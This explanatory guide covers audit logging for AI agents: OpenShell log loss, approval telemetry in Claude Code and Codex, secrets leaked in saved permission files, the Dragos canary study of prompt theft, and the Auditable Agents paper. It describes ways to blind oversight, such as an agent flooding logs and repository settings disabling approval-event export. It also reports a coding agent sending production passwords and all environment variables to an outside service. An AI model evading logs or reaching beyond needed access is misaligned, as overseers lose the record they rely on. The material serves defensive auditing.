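| Supervisor's files | The three most recent files in each format | Daily rotation removes old files; on Docker, all are lost when the supervisor's container stops |

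The gateway's 2,000 lines may not last long. If an agent makes 10 web requests a minute and each produces a network line and an HTTP line, it fills the memory in

2,000 ÷ (10 × 2) = 100 minutes

An investigator who looked the next morning would find nothing from the afternoon of the refund. A compromised agent could also deliberately fill the memory by attempting thousands of forbidden connections. The gateway would then discard its oldest lines, and the supervisor's console might drop the newest ones.

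Short-lived sandboxes make the problem worse. The shop might start a new sandbox for each customer so that no customer's data is left for the next one. If it used the option that deletes the sandbox at the end, the shop would also lose the gateway's log for that customer.

When the log is overloaded, the supervisor drops log lines rather than delay its decisions until the log catches up. This keeps the agent working, but the supervisor may allow a connection without leaving a lasting record. A shop might prefer to hold a payment request until it has safely stored the event. OpenShell's documentation describes no such option for the supervisor's log, so the shop would have to add that step to its payment software.

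Some losses can be detected. Anyone watching the live log gets a warning when the gateway skips lines. The events for each inspected request also have sequence numbers starting at 1, so if events 1 and 3 are present, event 2 is missing. Readers can't use these numbers to detect the loss of the last event or of all the events for a request. They can detect a request that is missing altogether if its identifier was saved in the shop's trace, just as they can use OPA's decision identifier to detect a missing decision.

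The shop should send the events to an outside store as OpenShell produces them, either by collecting the JSON output or through OpenShell's OpenTelemetry export. It also needs to collect the sandbox container's log separately, or it will lose the file-protection events. Even then, if the log contains no connection to the payment service, the shop should check the service's own records before concluding that the agent never called it.

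## Claude Code and Codex: recording who approved an action

OPA's log can show that a refund needed approval, but it doesn't record whether anyone gave it. Coding agents ask their users for permission many times a day, and two of them, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have dedicated events for the answers. Both can export their events through OpenTelemetry, but the export is off by default.

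### One command in Claude Code

Suppose Jonas, a developer at the shop, asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in the refund software. The model edits the code and then proposes to run `git push origin refund-fix`, which uploads the change to the company's code server. Claude Code asks Jonas for permission, he chooses "Yes", and the command runs. With tracing on, the spans follow a structure that Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents:

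```
claude_code.interaction                   Jonas's request
├── claude_code.llm_request               the model proposes the command
└── claude_code.tool                      the whole tool call
    ├── claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user  the wait for a decision
    └── claude_code.tool.execution        the command runs
```

The wait for permission has its own span here, which records the decision, its source and how long it took. Under OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the wait would appear only as a gap between two spans. If Jonas accepted a long command after 400 milliseconds, he probably did not read it. A longer wait is only weak evidence that he did, since he may have been away from his desk.

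Claude Code also exports events, which a company can collect without the spans. A `tool_decision` event records "accept" or "reject" and the source of the decision. When the tool finishes, a `tool_result` event records the outcome, the duration, the size of the input and output, and the source of the decision again. If Jonas had chosen "No", Claude Code would have exported a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`.

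Both events and the tool's span carry the same `tool_use_id`, the ID given to each call in the model's response. An investigator can use it to match an approval to the command's execution, even if the agent ran several similar commands within a minute. `prompt.id` connects the events to Jonas's original request.

Anthropic describes the events as the audit data source for Claude Code. The spans are in beta, and their names and attributes may change between releases.

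### A person, a saved rule or an automatic mode

Suppose the push published a file of customer addresses. If Jonas approved this particular command, the shop would want to know what he saw on his screen. If a rule he saved in March let it through, nobody looked at the command, and the shop should narrow the rule. If Claude Code was in a mode that approves actions automatically, the shop would need to find out who turned that mode on. An entry containing only "accept" would look the same in all three cases.

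Claude Code's source field has six values, and some of them mean something different in non-interactive runs. A run is non-interactive when a script starts it with the `-p` option or a program starts it through Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

| Source | Interactive session | Non-interactive run |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | A setting, rule, mode or earlier approval decided | A setting or mode decided, or the request for permission failed |
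| `hook` | Custom code attached to Claude Code decided | The same |
| `user_permanent` | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" | That choice, or a later call that matched the saved rule |
| `user_temporary` | The user approved once or for the rest of the session | That choice, or a later call that it covered |
| `user_reject` | The user chose "No" | That choice, or a match with a rule in the user's settings that denies the call |
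| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question | The same, or someone interrupted the run while the question was pending |

The value `config` can mean a company policy, a rule that Jonas saved, an automatic mode or a tool that Claude Code always treats as safe. Anthropic states that the event does not indicate which one applied. A separate event, `permission_mode_changed`, can narrow this down. If Jonas switched to `bypassPermissions` mode at 10:00 and the push followed at 10:05, the mode is a likely explanation. But that event records only changes, so a session that started in `bypassPermissions` mode might not include it.

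The differences between the two columns can also mislead anyone counting human approvals across both kinds of run. Suppose Jonas saves a rule that allows `git push`, and a nightly job runs under his settings. The job's pushes will carry the source `user_permanent`, whereas the same rule would produce `config` in an interactive session. The count would then include the nightly pushes as decisions by Jonas, although he didn't review them. The shop can avoid this by adding its own label to the nightly job's telemetry.

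Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code reported a failed permission request as `user_reject`, so records from those versions may show a technical fault as a person's refusal. The exported data includes the version number.

### What an approval event needs

For the push, a complete approval event could look like this:

```
time           10:05:31
tool_use_id    toolu_51
action_shown   git push origin refund-fix
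approver       jonas@shop.example
decided_by     person
scope          this command only
expires        10:10:31
```

The recorded action has to be the one Jonas saw on his screen, because the agent may run a different one. In Claude Code, a permission decision can rewrite the tool's input, so the parameters in the `tool_decision` event can differ from those in the `tool_result` event. An investigator who had only the executed command might blame Jonas for a command he never saw. If the command contains a secret, the event can hold a redacted copy and a keyed hash of the full text.

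Each event should record the approver in two fields, one for the account and one for whether the approval came from a person, a rule or an automatic mode. If it came from a rule, the event should also refer to the approval that created the rule, so that an investigator can find out who saved it and when.

The scope records whether the permission covers one command or every `git push` in the repository. The expiry might be a time, the end of the session or "none". Without these two fields, an investigator cannot tell whether Jonas's morning approval also covered an afternoon push. The `tool_use_id` links the approval to the execution.

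### How Codex records a decision

Codex has a similar pair of events. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, `codex.tool_decision` records whether Codex got approval for an action and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. `codex.tool_result` records how long the action took, whether it succeeded and a snippet of the output. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the same fields and adds that each event's metadata includes the sandbox and approval settings. An investigator can therefore see which approval policy applied to the session without working it out from earlier changes.

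In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that a user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A fuller list of Codex's events has included a separate value for session approvals, `approved_for_session`, and a `call_id` that links the decision to the result. OpenAI's two documentation pages mention neither, so before relying on either, a company should check the events from the version it runs.

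Codex can also send approval requests to a second AI agent, a feature called auto-review. The reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization for them. It denies actions it rates as critical. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

A model makes this kind of approval, not a person or a fixed rule, but the documented source field offers only "configuration" and "user". OpenAI does not specify which value an automatic review produces. If it produced "user", the log would attribute a model's judgment to Jonas. The Codex app shows the outcome of each review and sometimes a risk level and an assessment of the user's authorization. These details would also be useful in the exported event.

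Neither product documents everything that an approval event needs:

| Needed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Only if the operator turns on tool details | Not among the documented fields of the decision event |
| Who or what decided | Account and one of six sources | User or configuration |
| Scope | Permanent or temporary, without the text of the rule | A session value in the fuller list only |
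| Expiry | No field | No documented field |
| Link to the execution | `tool_use_id` | `call_id`, in the fuller list only |

Claude Code also doesn't always record exactly how much a user approved. When Jonas approves a file edit, `user_temporary` can mean that he approved only that edit or all further edits in the session.

### What each product leaves out by default

Both products leave out prompt text unless the operator turns it on. Claude Code's events contain only the size of tool output by default, while Codex's result event includes a snippet of that output. OpenAI advises customers to treat tool arguments and outputs as sensitive and to redact them at the collector or in the SIEM where possible. If Codex printed a configuration file containing a password, the password could reach the telemetry even with prompt logging off.

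Claude Code has separate switches for different kinds of content:

| Switch | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The text of the user's requests |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, web addresses, other tool arguments, full error messages, and the names of external tools |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output and the results of web and external tools, on spans only |
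| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The whole conversation sent to the model, and its responses |

With all of them off, the events for the push would show that a tool called `Bash` ran a command successfully with Jonas's approval. In recent versions, the span would also show that the program was `git`, but not that it pushed anything. The record has even less detail for tools on an MCP server that the shop set up itself, because their names appear only as `mcp_tool`. If Claude Code used such a server to reach the payment system, the default events would look the same for a refund as for a lookup.

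The second switch is therefore hard to avoid for a security record, and Anthropic's example for sending events to a SIEM turns it on. But it also exports each command in full, including any passwords. A team using it needs a collector rule to remove secrets and restricted access to these events.

The first switch also records the model's replies, unless the operator sets `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` to 0. With it on, recent versions put the prompt text in both `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a collector rule that deletes only `prompt` leaves a complete copy in `prompt_text`.

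The third switch requires tracing and truncates each value at 60 kilobytes by default. It records output only when a call succeeds. If a command printed customer records and then failed, the trace would not contain them.

OpenAI's documentation recommends keeping prompt logging off unless a company's policy explicitly permits it, but the configuration OpenAI published from its own offices turns it on. When a security alert at OpenAI concerns Codex, an AI system reads the original request, the approvals and the tool results, and passes its analysis to the security team. The request can help explain why an agent opened an unusual file. At the shop, developers might paste customers' complaints into their requests, and the same setting would then record customer data in the log.

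Even when the events leave out content, they contain personal data. Claude Code includes the e-mail address of a user signed in with a Claude account. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork, another of its agents, warns that the address is in every event and suggests filtering it in the telemetry system. If an approval record used a stable internal staff number instead of the address, the shop could still identify the approver.

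### Who controls the destination and the switches

If each developer configured telemetry separately, some would forget, and others might send it to the wrong place. Claude Code therefore accepts *managed settings*, which an administrator controls. For the shop they might include:

```
{
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY": "1",
    "OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER": "otlp",
    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_PROTOCOL": "grpc",
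    "OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT": "https://collector.shop.example:4317",
    "OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS": "1",
    "OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS": "0"
  }
}
```

The endpoint line fixes the destination. When Claude Code starts, it removes any address the developer has set for an individual signal (metrics, events or traces). Before version 2.1.217, such an address took priority over the managed one, so a developer could redirect the events. If the managed settings contain a credential for the collector, Claude Code also removes the developer's addresses, because it might otherwise send the credential to a server the company did not choose.

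Fixing the destination doesn't limit what Claude Code collects, so the example also sets the content switches. Even with the destination fixed, a developer can turn off the events, or print them on the screen instead of exporting them, unless the managed settings include `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER`. Metrics and traces have similar settings, which the shop also has to add if it depends on those signals.

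A code repository can contain settings for Claude Code, and developers often download repositories written by strangers. If those settings could choose where telemetry goes, an attacker could use them to collect a developer's prompts and commands. Claude Code therefore ignores repository settings that turn telemetry on, choose its destination or capture content. But repository settings can turn a signal off, unless the managed settings, a settings file named at startup or the environment already sets that signal's exporter. Without the `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` line, a malicious repository could stop the export of approval events from Jonas's session.

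Codex is stricter on this point. It ignores the whole telemetry block in a repository's configuration and prints a warning, so a repository cannot turn telemetry on or off. It is less clear whether an administrator can stop developers from changing telemetry settings. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change during a session. It does not list telemetry as a requirement, and OpenAI's example puts the telemetry block in the ordinary configuration file.

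The shop can check that its settings have taken effect by collecting Claude Code's `managed_settings_resolved` event, which shows where a session's managed settings came from. An optional hash of the policy makes it easy to find machines with a different one. Anthropic leaves the hash off by default because someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses.

### Checking that decision events arrive

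Decision events matter most in non-interactive runs, where often nobody is watching and the log may be the only evidence of what Claude Code refused. A refused call has no `tool_result` event, so the decision event is the only event that records it. For an accepted call, the `tool_result` event also records the source of the decision.

Anthropic's documentation explains what the decision source means in non-interactive runs, which implies that Claude Code should export the events in those runs too. The shop can test its own version by starting a run with `-p` in which Claude Code should allow one command and refuse another. The run should produce two decision events and one result event. In normal operation, a `tool_result` without a `tool_decision` for the same `tool_use_id` is a warning sign. If tracing is on, the span for the permission wait also records the decision.

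Events can also be lost before they reach the collector. If an agent built with Anthropic's toolkit cannot reach the collector, it keeps working and, by default, drops the telemetry without reporting an error. It normally sends events every five seconds, so killing the process can lose any that have not yet been sent. With Codex, turning off network access also blocks the export to the collector, unless the operator makes an exception for the collector's address.

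### When the user field names the wrong person

Claude Code has no account of its own in the sessions that Jonas starts himself, so the events name his Claude account. This is accurate when he approved the action, but the events also name him when a rule made the decision. If Claude Code uses an API key or reaches the model through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only identifiers for the installation and the session, and the shop has to add the user's identity itself.

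A label added this way is only as reliable as whoever sets it. Companies can get stronger evidence by having developers sign in through Anthropic's gateway for Claude apps, which takes the identity from the company's login system. Claude Code then ignores attempts to replace that identity with a custom label.

Claude Tag lets members of an organization give Claude tasks in a Slack channel, and it uses one shared identity for the whole organization. Anthropic warns against relying on the user fields to identify the person who tagged Claude. If someone in the channel asked for the push, an investigator would have to identify them by following the session identifier to the transcript or finding the request in Slack. The shop should save the link between the session and the request when the session starts, because the transcript or the message may be gone later.

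These sessions are also harder to connect to a protected collector. They do not receive the managed settings that Anthropic's servers deliver, so an administrator has to configure them through their cloud environment's variables. Anthropic advises against putting the collector's credential in those variables because everyone who uses the environment can read them.

The shop's refund agent has a similar problem if the shop built it with Anthropic's toolkit. The identity fields contain the credential that the agent uses to call Anthropic, no matter which customer wrote in. Anthropic recommends attaching the end user's identity to each request as an extra attribute. The shop could use a keyed hash of the customer number for this.

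The extra attributes cannot include Maria's name, because the software sets them when a request starts, before the approver is known. The shop therefore has to write its own approval event when Maria clicks to approve the refund, with her name and the refund's `tool_use_id`.

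## Two studies of leaked agent records: saved approvals and prompts sent to providers

Claude Code can export approval events. It also saves permanent approvals in a file on the developer's computer and checks that file before running later commands. On 5 November 2026 Apiiro, an application security company, reported that developers had published passwords and keys in such files. Two weeks later Dragos, which sells security products for industrial systems, reported that outsiders had read and used secrets from prompts sent to AI providers.

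### How a saved approval kept a password

Suppose Claude Code wants to look up a refund in the shop's database and proposes this command to Jonas:

```
PGPASSWORD=sunflower psql -h db.shop.example -U refunds
```

The first part gives the password "sunflower" to `psql`, a database program. If Jonas chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the whole command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a settings file in the project folder:

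```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=sunflower psql -h db.shop.example -U refunds)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first rule above is a pattern that covers any command starting with `npm test`. The second covers one exact command, so it includes the password. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a similar file containing an access token. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current Claude models and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to either model.

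The file should stay on Jonas's computer. When Claude Code creates the file, it adds it to a list of files for Git, the program that tracks code changes, to ignore. But the list is part of Jonas's Git settings on that computer and isn't copied with the project. If he copies the folder to another machine, Git there may include the file in the next commit (a saved set of changes). The list also has no effect on a file that someone has already committed.

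### What Apiiro counted

Apiiro searched public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, from 1 to 3 November. Press accounts give several totals, which differ because they cover different files:

| What the total covers | Files | Repositories | Distinct secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public copies of the local settings file | 104,185 | 103,617 | not applicable |
| Copies with at least one secret | 1,122 | 1,105 | 1,379 |
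| The same, plus older versions, shared settings files and saved chat transcripts | not reported | 1,994 | 2,539 |

The 1,105 repositories appear to be the ones that held the 1,122 files, since a repository can contain more than one copy. According to iTnews, the 2,539 secrets include some found in other kinds of file, although Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* presents them as if they all came from the 104,185 settings files. Of the settings files, 1.1% contained a secret.

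That percentage applies to published files, not to everyone who uses Claude Code. Apiiro could not see private repositories, and the sample does not include developers who kept the file off GitHub.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database, and 43 were logins for public servers. Apiiro classified the values by their format and context and did not try them, as menow.fr's *Claude Code : ce clic pour gagner du temps* points out. One organization confirmed that its key had been live. Separately, GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, found 31,088 distinct credentials that developers had pushed to GitHub in these files since January 2025, and 5,343 (17%) worked when it detected them, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026).

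Both companies benefit if customers worry about leaked secrets. However, the files were public, and two separate searches found the same problem.

### Claude Code's part in publishing the files

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code had not historically removed secrets and that his team was looking into prevention. He argued that people must have created the exposed files by hand and committed them, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore any such file it creates.

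GitGuardian disputes the first part of this argument. It checked about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret in a rule with exactly the form the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that Claude Code wrote the rules, but it doesn't show how the files got into Git.

Apiiro found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories (49%), Claude was listed as co-author of a commit that changed the settings file. Claude Code seems to have taken part in committing the file in about half the cases. The co-author label doesn't establish whether Claude Code selected the file itself or Jonas told it to commit everything in the folder, or whether that commit added the secret.

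Once Jonas has published the password, deleting the rule is not enough, because the old version remains in Git's history and in other people's copies of the project. The file can also leak through software images and packages. GitGuardian found one access token in 559 versions of a single software image. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 JavaScript packages and found 428 copies of the settings file, 33 of them with live credentials. Jonas therefore has to change the database password first and clean up the files afterwards.

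### Why scanners miss an ordinary password

Apiiro ran two popular secret scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215, so the two overlapped on only 300. A team using only Gitleaks would have missed 50% of the files, and a team using only TruffleHog would have missed 43%.

Scanners work well for keys with a fixed format. For example, many AWS key identifiers start with `AKIA`, followed by 16 capital letters or digits, and a scanner can search for that pattern. It can't find "sunflower" this way because the word has no such format.

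A scanner can also look for text that seems random. A common measure is the entropy of the string,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of the string that consists of character i. The nine letters of "sunflower" are all different, so each has a share of 1/9 and H = log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. A random key of 40 letters and digits usually scores above 4.5. A scanner with a threshold of 4 would catch the key and miss the password.

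It would also miss every password shorter than 16 characters, even a random one, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n. Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch "sunflower", but also "authorize", because both words have nine different letters and therefore the same score.

The surrounding command is a better clue. A scanner could flag whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=`, but it would need a separate rule for each program, and the same notation can have different meanings. The `-p` in `mysql -psunflower` is followed by a password, while the `-p` in `ssh -p 2222` is followed by a port number. A rule that flagged every `-p` would raise so many false alarms that developers would probably turn it off.

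### Saving an approval without its secret

The permission that Jonas gave does not depend on the value of the password. He could have approved this command instead:

```
PGPASSWORD="$REFUND_DB_PASSWORD" psql -h db.shop.example -U refunds
```

The saved rule would then contain only the name of an environment variable, and the command would still work after a password change. Cybernews reports similar advice, in which the variable points to a credential in a secrets manager, a program that stores secrets separately.

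This keeps the password out of the approval, but the agent may still see it. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by NordLayer, which sells monitoring tools, in which a coding agent needed one access token from a configuration file. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the agent read the whole file and sent the contents, including production passwords, to an outside AI service. When the file was missing from a new copy of the project, the agent printed all the computer's environment variables.

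A pattern such as `Bash(psql:*)` would also keep the password out of the settings file, but it would allow far more than Jonas approved, including a command that deletes the refunds table. Claude Code could instead not save a permanent rule when a command seems to contain a secret, and ask again next time. Cherny said his team planned to try built-in secret scanning. This would help with tokens in known formats but could miss "sunflower" for the same reasons as other scanners.

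### Canary credentials and the Dragos experiment

The NordLayer agent sent real passwords to an AI service, but nobody outside that service could tell what happened to them. Dragos studied this with *canary credentials*, which no legitimate program has any reason to use, so any attempt to use one is a sign that someone has read the place where it was hidden.

An AWS key makes a good canary because a genuine key can give access to nothing. A researcher creates the key in an empty account, and AWS records the time and network address of each attempt to use it. Thieves often try stolen AWS keys quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes how a security researcher left canary keys in files on decoy servers. A thief took 53 of them over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft.

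From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, sent nearly two million prompts containing canaries to AI services. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt contained a web address, a fake login and an AWS key that existed nowhere else. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that the team sent each secret in only one request to one provider. If someone used a key, Dragos could look up when it had sent that key, to which model and by which route.

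The route matters because a prompt may pass through several companies. OpenRouter, for instance, gives developers one connection to many models and passes each request to an *inference provider*, a company that runs the model. Some providers buy capacity from others and resell it. Moore's team mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds included a system the team could not identify.

### What happened to the canaries

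*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored. In the largest case, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and used the keys to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. They looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to start AI models and create accounts that would let them return later. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July and notes that none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos contacted them.

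Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts through standard logging. An agent's prompts can contain a great deal of text. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher put a decoy model service on the internet. The service received a request from a real coding agent, containing the conversation history and everything else the agent was working with.

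Use of a canary proves that its contents reached someone, but not who passed them on. Several of Moore's conclusions therefore rest on a further inference:

| What Dragos observed | What Moore inferred | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used keys from prompts sent to one provider | An attacker was inside that provider's systems | A leak at another company on the same route |
| Some stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before the model ran | The attacker copied requests where they entered the provider's systems | A copy made earlier on the route |
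| Identical requests to one model led to use of the secrets after some resellers' routes | Those resellers logged prompts and passed them to people who used the secrets | An intruder at the reseller |
| A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models | The prompts stayed in use after the model had answered | Software that opens links automatically |

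Comparing resellers is a sound way to narrow down the source, because the model and the request stay the same and only the route changes. The comparison is less useful for telling a dishonest reseller from a hacked one.

Web addresses are weaker evidence than keys because a link scanner may open an address without anyone reading the prompt. But some visits are hard to explain that way. Techno-Science's *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* reports that someone in China opened a link 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that several other devices then opened it. Cybernews reports that one link appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

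The experiment cannot show how often AI services in general leak data, because Dragos chose which services and routes to test, and the canaries could reveal a theft only if someone used the stolen data. A thief who copied prompts to get the source code in them and ignored the keys would have gone unnoticed.

### What the providers said

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company stated that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It removed three providers and notified potentially affected customers. It also withdrew 125 endpoints (connections to particular models) from its *zero data retention* scheme, under which providers do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary.

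Four providers published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarizes:

| Provider | Explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests from OpenRouter | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
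| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to the company that had developed the model | 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | After an incident involving another company, it withdrew its models for testing | not reported |

ENTER.CO names the first three as the providers that OpenRouter removed, but this is unconfirmed. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named the removed providers, and *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter still had not named them on 1 December. The three removed providers may also differ from the three that Dragos found to be breached, since Novita described a routing mistake rather than a break-in.

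Dragos sells supply-chain security software, so it has an interest in making AI supply chains look dangerous. But OpenRouter acted on its findings, and the providers admitted incidents of their own, so the main finding does not depend only on Dragos's account.

The explanations also show that a promise not to store prompts offers limited protection. It would have protected the samples at Together AI, had the company applied it to them, but it would not have stopped an attacker on Phala's server from copying requests as they arrived. Novita's routing error sent prompts to another company, which might have had a different policy.

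### Redaction before the prompt leaves

A collector can remove a customer's card number from the shop's trace, but not from the provider's logs or a thief's copy. Stolen keys are in use within hours, so even a nightly clean-up would come too late.

The shop therefore has to filter the prompt before sending it. The card number is fairly easy to filter because its format is known, and the software can replace it with "[card number]" because the agent does not need it to refund an existing order. Passwords are harder to filter, as the settings files showed, so it is safer to keep them out of any file or command output that the agent can read. Radware's *The New .env* warns about the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every session, since a secret in one of them goes directly into the model's context.

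The agent needs some sensitive text to answer, so that text has to go to the provider, and the shop can only choose who receives it. Moore recommends running models on one's own machines where possible, and otherwise dealing directly with a major provider instead of accepting a router's default selection.

### Testing the shop's own records with canaries

The shop can use the same method to find out whether someone is reading its agent's records. One canary is not enough, because the same text exists in several copies. Canaries added at different points narrow down the source:

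| Canary | Where the shop adds it | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A | In a test customer's complaint | The provider, the transcript and all copies of the trace |
| B | In a field of the trace, after the model call | The collector, the tracing vendor and the SIEM |
| C | In the collector, only in the copy for the tracing vendor | The tracing vendor |

If someone uses canary C, the leak is at the vendor or on the way there. If someone uses only canary A, that suggests a leak at the provider or in the transcript, but this is less certain because a thief with the whole trace might have tried only one of the keys.

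The shop should search its stored records for the canaries without waiting for an alarm, as with the dummy keys in OpenShell's logs. If it finds A in the trace, its redaction has failed. If redaction removed A and B as intended, they can't reveal a thief in the trace store, so the shop would have to exempt a few canaries from its redaction rules to detect one. It should also compare the network address in each alarm with its own, because its agent, if it can run commands, might set off the alarm by trying a key it finds in a complaint.

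A long silence is weak evidence that nobody is reading the records. Suppose a thief copies everything but tries only one key in a hundred, chosen at random. With 10 canaries, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

and the shop would need about 300 canaries to raise it to 95%. Even then, a thief who wanted customers' addresses and had no interest in keys would not set off an alarm.

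## The Auditable Agents study: whether a record can settle a question and be trusted

A canary can show that someone has read the shop's records. If a customer disputes a refund, the shop also needs to know whether the records contain enough to settle the dispute and whether anyone has changed them. *Auditable Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Yi Nian, Aojie Yuan and colleagues at four American universities, sets out conditions for answering both questions and supports its argument with three experiments.

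### One email and two attempts to send it

The paper's main example is a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The log shows the database query and the email, but not that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked that email, or that a person approved a second attempt with changed text. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent an ordinary email or found a way around the block.

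The paper names five conditions, which it calls dimensions, for a defensible verdict:

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to know about the email |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| Lifecycle coverage | The blocked attempt, the rewriting and the approval |
| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the company's rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Which people and programs were behind the email |
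| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record |

A record can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The log in the example fails on lifecycle coverage even if it contains the full text of the email. Evidence integrity affects all the rest, because an auditor cannot rely on an approval entry that anyone could have added later.

### Measuring what a record leaves out

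Each dimension has two measures. For actions, they are:

action coverage = recorded relevant actions ÷ all relevant actions

record fidelity = average share of the necessary fields that the log has for each recorded action

The email run had four relevant actions: the query, the blocked attempt, the approval and the final email. The log contains only the query and the final email, so its action coverage is 50%. Suppose each action needs four fields, and the log has all four for the query but only two for the email. Its record fidelity is then (4/4 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 75%. Both measures are necessary because a log could list every tool call but omit their arguments.

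*Phase coverage* is the share of lifecycle phases that appear in the record, and *gap burden* is the total length of the missing phases. If the rewriting counts as a fifth phase, the log covers two of five phases (40%) and has a gap burden of three steps. A log that missed a phase of 1,000 steps could have the same phase coverage but a far larger gap burden.

Responsibility attribution depends on the chain from the tool back to the principal. It is measured by the share of actions whose whole chain is in the record and by the average length of the chain up to the first gap. Suppose a refund's chain runs from the payment tool to the payment agent, the support agent and the support department. If the log omits the support agent, only the first two links count, even if the log names the department. Delegation identifiers would help an investigator bridge that gap.

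For policies, the study measures the share of rules that an auditor can decide from the record and the delay before a violation becomes apparent. If the shop paid an unapproved refund at 14:07 and the violation first became apparent in its records at 9:00 the next morning, the delay was 18 hours and 53 minutes. For integrity, the study uses a four-level scale of protection and measures the time needed to verify the record.

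A system counts as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven of these measures, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. The coverage measures also compare the record with what happened, which an auditor of a real incident does not know. The shop could calculate these measures for a test run whose steps it controlled, or estimate them by comparing its log with the payment service's.

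### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The shop's rule is that a refund above 25 euros needs prior approval. When an auditor checks a refund against this rule, the verdict can be "complies", "violates" or "undecidable". *Auditable Agents* proves that if a rule needs a certain field and no relevant entry has it, the verdict is undecidable, no matter how many entries there are:

if f ∈ F_π, and f ∉ F̂(s) for every s ∈ S_π, then π(L) = ⊥

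Here F_π is the set of fields that rule π needs, and S_π is the set of steps that could help decide that rule. F̂(s) is the set of fields an auditor can recover about step s from the record L, and ⊥ means undecidable.

The refund rule needs the amount, the time of payment, the approver's answer, the time of that answer and the refund it covered. Some possible records are:

| Amount | Paid | Approval in the record | Verdict |
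|---|---|---|---|
| 40 euros | 14:07 | Yes, at 14:06, for this refund | Complies |
| 40 euros | 14:07 | Yes, at 14:09, for this refund | Violates |
| 40 euros | 14:07 | Yes, for this refund, but without a time | Undecidable |
| 40 euros | 14:07 | None | Violates, if the log of approvals is complete |
| 20 euros | 14:07 | None | Complies, because the rule requires no approval |

If the shop's software never saved approval times, every approved refund above 25 euros would end up in the third row. The paper concedes that the result is not deep. In practice, it serves as a reminder to list the fields each rule needs before deployment.

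Taken literally, the result is too strict for the last row. The rule needs the time of approval, but the amount alone settles a 20-euro refund. The result also doesn't guarantee an answer when every field appears somewhere in the record. If one approval has a time and another doesn't, the second refund is still undecidable.

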